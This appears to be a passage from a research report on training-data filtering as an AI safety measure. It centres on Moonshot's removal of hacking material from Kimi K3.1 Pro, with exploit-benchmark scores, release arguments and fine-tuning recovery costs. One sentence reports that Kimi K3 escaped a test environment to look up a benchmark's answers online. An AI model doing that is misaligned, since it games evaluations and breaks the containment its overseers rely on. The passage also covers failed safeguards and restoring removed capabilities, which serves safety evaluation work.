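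The text also covers much more than dangerous material. The cybersecurity data included papers on networks and operating systems, and most virology papers would be of little use to someone planning an attack. A model could therefore become noticeably worse at predicting such papers and still retain a few dangerous facts, or lose those facts with almost no change in its average loss.

Compute ratios from different studies are not comparable. For the biology that SGTM removed, Shilov and colleagues' figures give a ratio of about 0.01, far below GRAM's 0.61 on deadline stories. But the subjects were very different, and Shilov and colleagues estimated compute from a series of ordinary models of different sizes, while Roland and colleagues used checkpoints from a single model's training. Comparing each method with a filtered model in the same experiment is more informative.

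Jin and colleagues use WMDP, which comes closer to measuring hazardous knowledge, and their models are large enough to do well on it. However, low multiple-choice scores can come from scrambled activations, as theirs partly did. A more convincing test would train a modular model large enough to score well on WMDP, delete the module for one subject, and then fine-tune the rest of the model on hundreds of millions of tokens about that subject.

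## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing hacking data from a frontier open model

Most of the filtering experiments used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, which are too small to be very dangerous. In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI reported that it had removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that competes with leading commercial systems. The removal came after pretraining, and most of the model's hacking skill remained.

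### Kimi K3 and its safeguards

K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026. Before Moonshot published the weights, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well the model could hack. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or attack a simulated network.

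The Assistant persona therefore gave almost no protection in this domain. One possible reason is that companies also write exploits to test their own software, so a developer that wants security teams as customers may not train its model to refuse requests for them.

K3 was much less capable than leading US models at exploiting software flaws. The institutes tested the models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Models earn credit for each stage of an exploit, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32.2%, while top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never reached the final stage, whereas the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

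The simulated network attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real network would be harder to attack. But the security firm Irregular also found K3 much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open models (*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

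The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards for these tests to measure capability. The public versions have the safeguards on, so someone planning an attack might get more help from K3 than from a more capable US model whose safeguards block the request.

The Decoder suggests that K3's training data may explain why it was weaker at hacking than at other tasks. The US government's science adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so those outputs would contain few examples of such help. If this is right, K3's training data was in effect filtered by accident. K3.1 Pro gives some indication of how much such filtering would matter, because Moonshot trained one version with security material and one without.

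### Removing data from mid-training and reinforcement learning

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more computing power spent on post-training and reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training increased. The company traced the improvement to security content in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning.

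Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training. The model still learns to predict the next piece of text, but from a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, often with a large share of code, mathematics and long documents. The annealing phase in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment served a similar purpose. Reinforcement learning on security tasks can reward the model directly for successful exploits.

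Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, and that the skill was a by-product of training on broad coding data. This is only partly convincing, since somebody had put security tasks into the reinforcement learning.

Moonshot removed the hacking data after K3's pretraining rather than from the start of it, so the removal could only limit what the model learned from then on. Anything K3 had learned about security in pretraining was still in the weights. If the filtered training began from the finished K3, the new model also kept whatever K3 had learned in post-training.

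### What the in-house test measured

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploit writing. The tasks include exploiting flaws in the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and other widely used software, according to *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026). The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To pass, it must run code of its choice in an isolated environment and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It has three attempts at each task and no strict time limit.

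Constantin (2026) gives four scores from this test in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The last column shows how many tasks each score would represent if the test had 21.

| Model | Solved | Failed | Solved out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5% | 19 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% | 17 |
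| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% | 18 |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But the released model still kept most of the improvement over K3:

$$\frac{81.0 - 33.3}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{47.7}{57.2} \approx 83\%$$

All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a multiple of that, such as 42 or 63. If it had 21, the scores with and without the removal differ by two tasks. Two equally good versions that failed six tasks between them would differ by at least two about two thirds of the time, so the measured effect could easily be chance. The improvement from 7 tasks with K3 to 17 with K3.1 Pro is much harder to explain by chance.

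Allowing three attempts also makes the effect of the removal look smaller. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the share solved within three attempts would be:

$$P_3 = 1 - (1-p)^3$$

Here *p* is the chance of success in one attempt. The scores would then correspond to a *p* of 54% without the removal, 43% for the released model and 13% for K3. The removal would therefore lower *p* by more than it lowers the headline figures, but an attacker could compensate by making more attempts. Under the same assumptions, an attacker would be more likely to succeed in five attempts with the released model than in three with the unfiltered one. In reality, tasks differ in difficulty, and the model may be unable to complete some of them in any number of attempts.

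Antipov points out that a score of 81% does not mean K3.1 Pro could break into four out of five programs. K3 took full control in a third of Moonshot's tasks but in none of the 41 on ExploitBench, so Moonshot's test is probably easier.

### Why most of the skill remained

A model that can read a large, unfamiliar codebase, debug it, run tools and correct its own mistakes can do much of the work of writing an exploit. These are ordinary programming abilities, and Moonshot wanted to keep them because they are what its customers pay for.

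Tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis suggest that K3.1 Pro improved most at this sort of work. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from K3's 13% to 67%. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, rose only from 47% to 52%. Post-training seems to have improved the model's ability to carry out long tasks much more than its knowledge.

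Security scores rose too, even though Moonshot had removed the security material. They went from 58% to 95% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, a cybersecurity test, and from 41% to 64% on the Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis (2026). The index is designed to measure how well AI agents find and fix flaws, so it covers defensive work as well as skills an attacker could use. These results don't isolate the effect of the removal, because Artificial Analysis did not test the unfiltered version.

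General programming skill may not fully explain the jump in exploit writing. On Moonshot's own benchmark of long coding projects, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%, a small gain by comparison. Some of the jump may have come from security knowledge that K3 already had but could not yet use well. In the password-lock experiments, training on one subject often released a hidden skill in another, and reinforcement learning on ordinary programming could have a similar effect on knowledge left over from pretraining. The filter may also have missed some security material, since a lesson on fixing a memory error often explains how the error could be exploited.

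Removing knowledge may also have less effect here because the test gives the model the vulnerable code and a hint, which could make up for the missing knowledge, as the abstracts did for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. The effect might be larger if the model had to find the flaw unaided, but an attacker can often supply the same information, because developers publish details of flaws when they fix them.

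O'Brien and colleagues expected filtering to work best on skills that depend on rare facts. Exploit writing depends on some of these, such as how a particular program manages its memory, but a capable model can work many of them out from the source code. If The Decoder is right about K3's training data, a shortage of offensive examples probably wasn't the main limit on K3, since K3.1 Pro improved greatly after Moonshot removed such examples. This is only suggestive, because The Decoder was explaining results on different tests.

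Removing more of the model's hacking ability might have required removing much of its programming ability too. It might also have made the model less useful for defence, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it.

### Moonshot's case for releasing the weights

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company does not claim to have made the model harmless, but it says K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that customers had already been able to use for three months or more. Another of its arguments is that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review, and that cyber capabilities should spread gradually.

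The benefit to defenders is plausible. A hospital or a small company may be unable to send its code to an outside service, but it could have an open model examined and then run it on machines it trusts. But attackers get the same model, and they need only one unrepaired flaw. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on how quickly they can find and fix flaws, which Moonshot's test doesn't measure.

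Maier's main objection is that outsiders cannot check the comparison with closed models, because it relies on an internal benchmark. Whether a release extends the frontier may also depend on which test is used. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored above the released K3.1 Pro and below the unfiltered version on Moonshot's test. If the test has 21 tasks, the removal took K3.1 Pro from one task ahead of DeepSeek to one task behind. On the Cyber Index, which also gives credit for repairs, Franzen reports 64% for K3.1 Pro and 57% for a version of the same DeepSeek model.

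Closed models are also a questionable standard for an open release, because their developers can still control who uses them. The best model already freely available is the more relevant comparison for an attacker whom those developers would block.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used that comparison when it decided whether to release its Inkling models. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says the decision depended mainly on whether the weights would add material risk beyond existing open models. The company considers it important, but not sufficient, that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities. It recommends widening access in stages, with each stage depending on evidence from the last.

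A rule that depends only on the frontier also becomes more permissive as closed models get better at hacking. It allows the release of open models that would have been unacceptable a few months earlier, whether or not defenders have kept up. Moonshot could answer that withholding its model would achieve little once others offer the same capability. That is a reasonable argument about one release, but if every developer relies on it, no absolute level of risk will stop a release.

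Removing hacking data also addresses only part of the problem. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, though nobody had asked it for help with a cyberattack. Removing hacking examples may make such an escape less likely to succeed, but it does little to make a model less likely to try.

### Recovery after release

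Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. By early December, no outside group appeared to have published a fine-tuning attack on them. Antipov notes that no one knows how hard it would be to restore the capabilities Moonshot had weakened, and that the company has offered no independent evidence that the method is durable.

OpenAI tried to answer this question for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in hazardous fields, using specially selected data and teaching it to use tools. The company also gave the model extra help during the tests, such as choosing the best of several answers. The resulting versions still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, across the company's internal tests. These scores are better evidence about an open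 release than scores taken before any attack, though a more skilled or better-funded attacker might have made the model more capable.

An attacker would start from K3.1 Pro, which already solves 81% of Moonshot's tasks. The computing cost is also unlikely to stop an organisation with money. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, roughly 15 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' whole model, so training on the same 300 million tokens would take about 15 times as much computation. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of the original attack at around $50, which would make this one about $750.

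The true cost would be higher, because all 2.8 trillion parameters have to fit in the memory of many linked processors, and reinforcement learning on long tasks uses far more computation than training on documents. The estimate also doesn't cover how much hacking skill 300 million tokens would restore.

AISI has a way to compare open and closed models, using short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty and longer attacks on simulated networks. Outside groups could run similar tests on K3.1 Pro before and after fine-tuning. To find out how much of the difference came from removing the hacking data, they would also need the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has not released.
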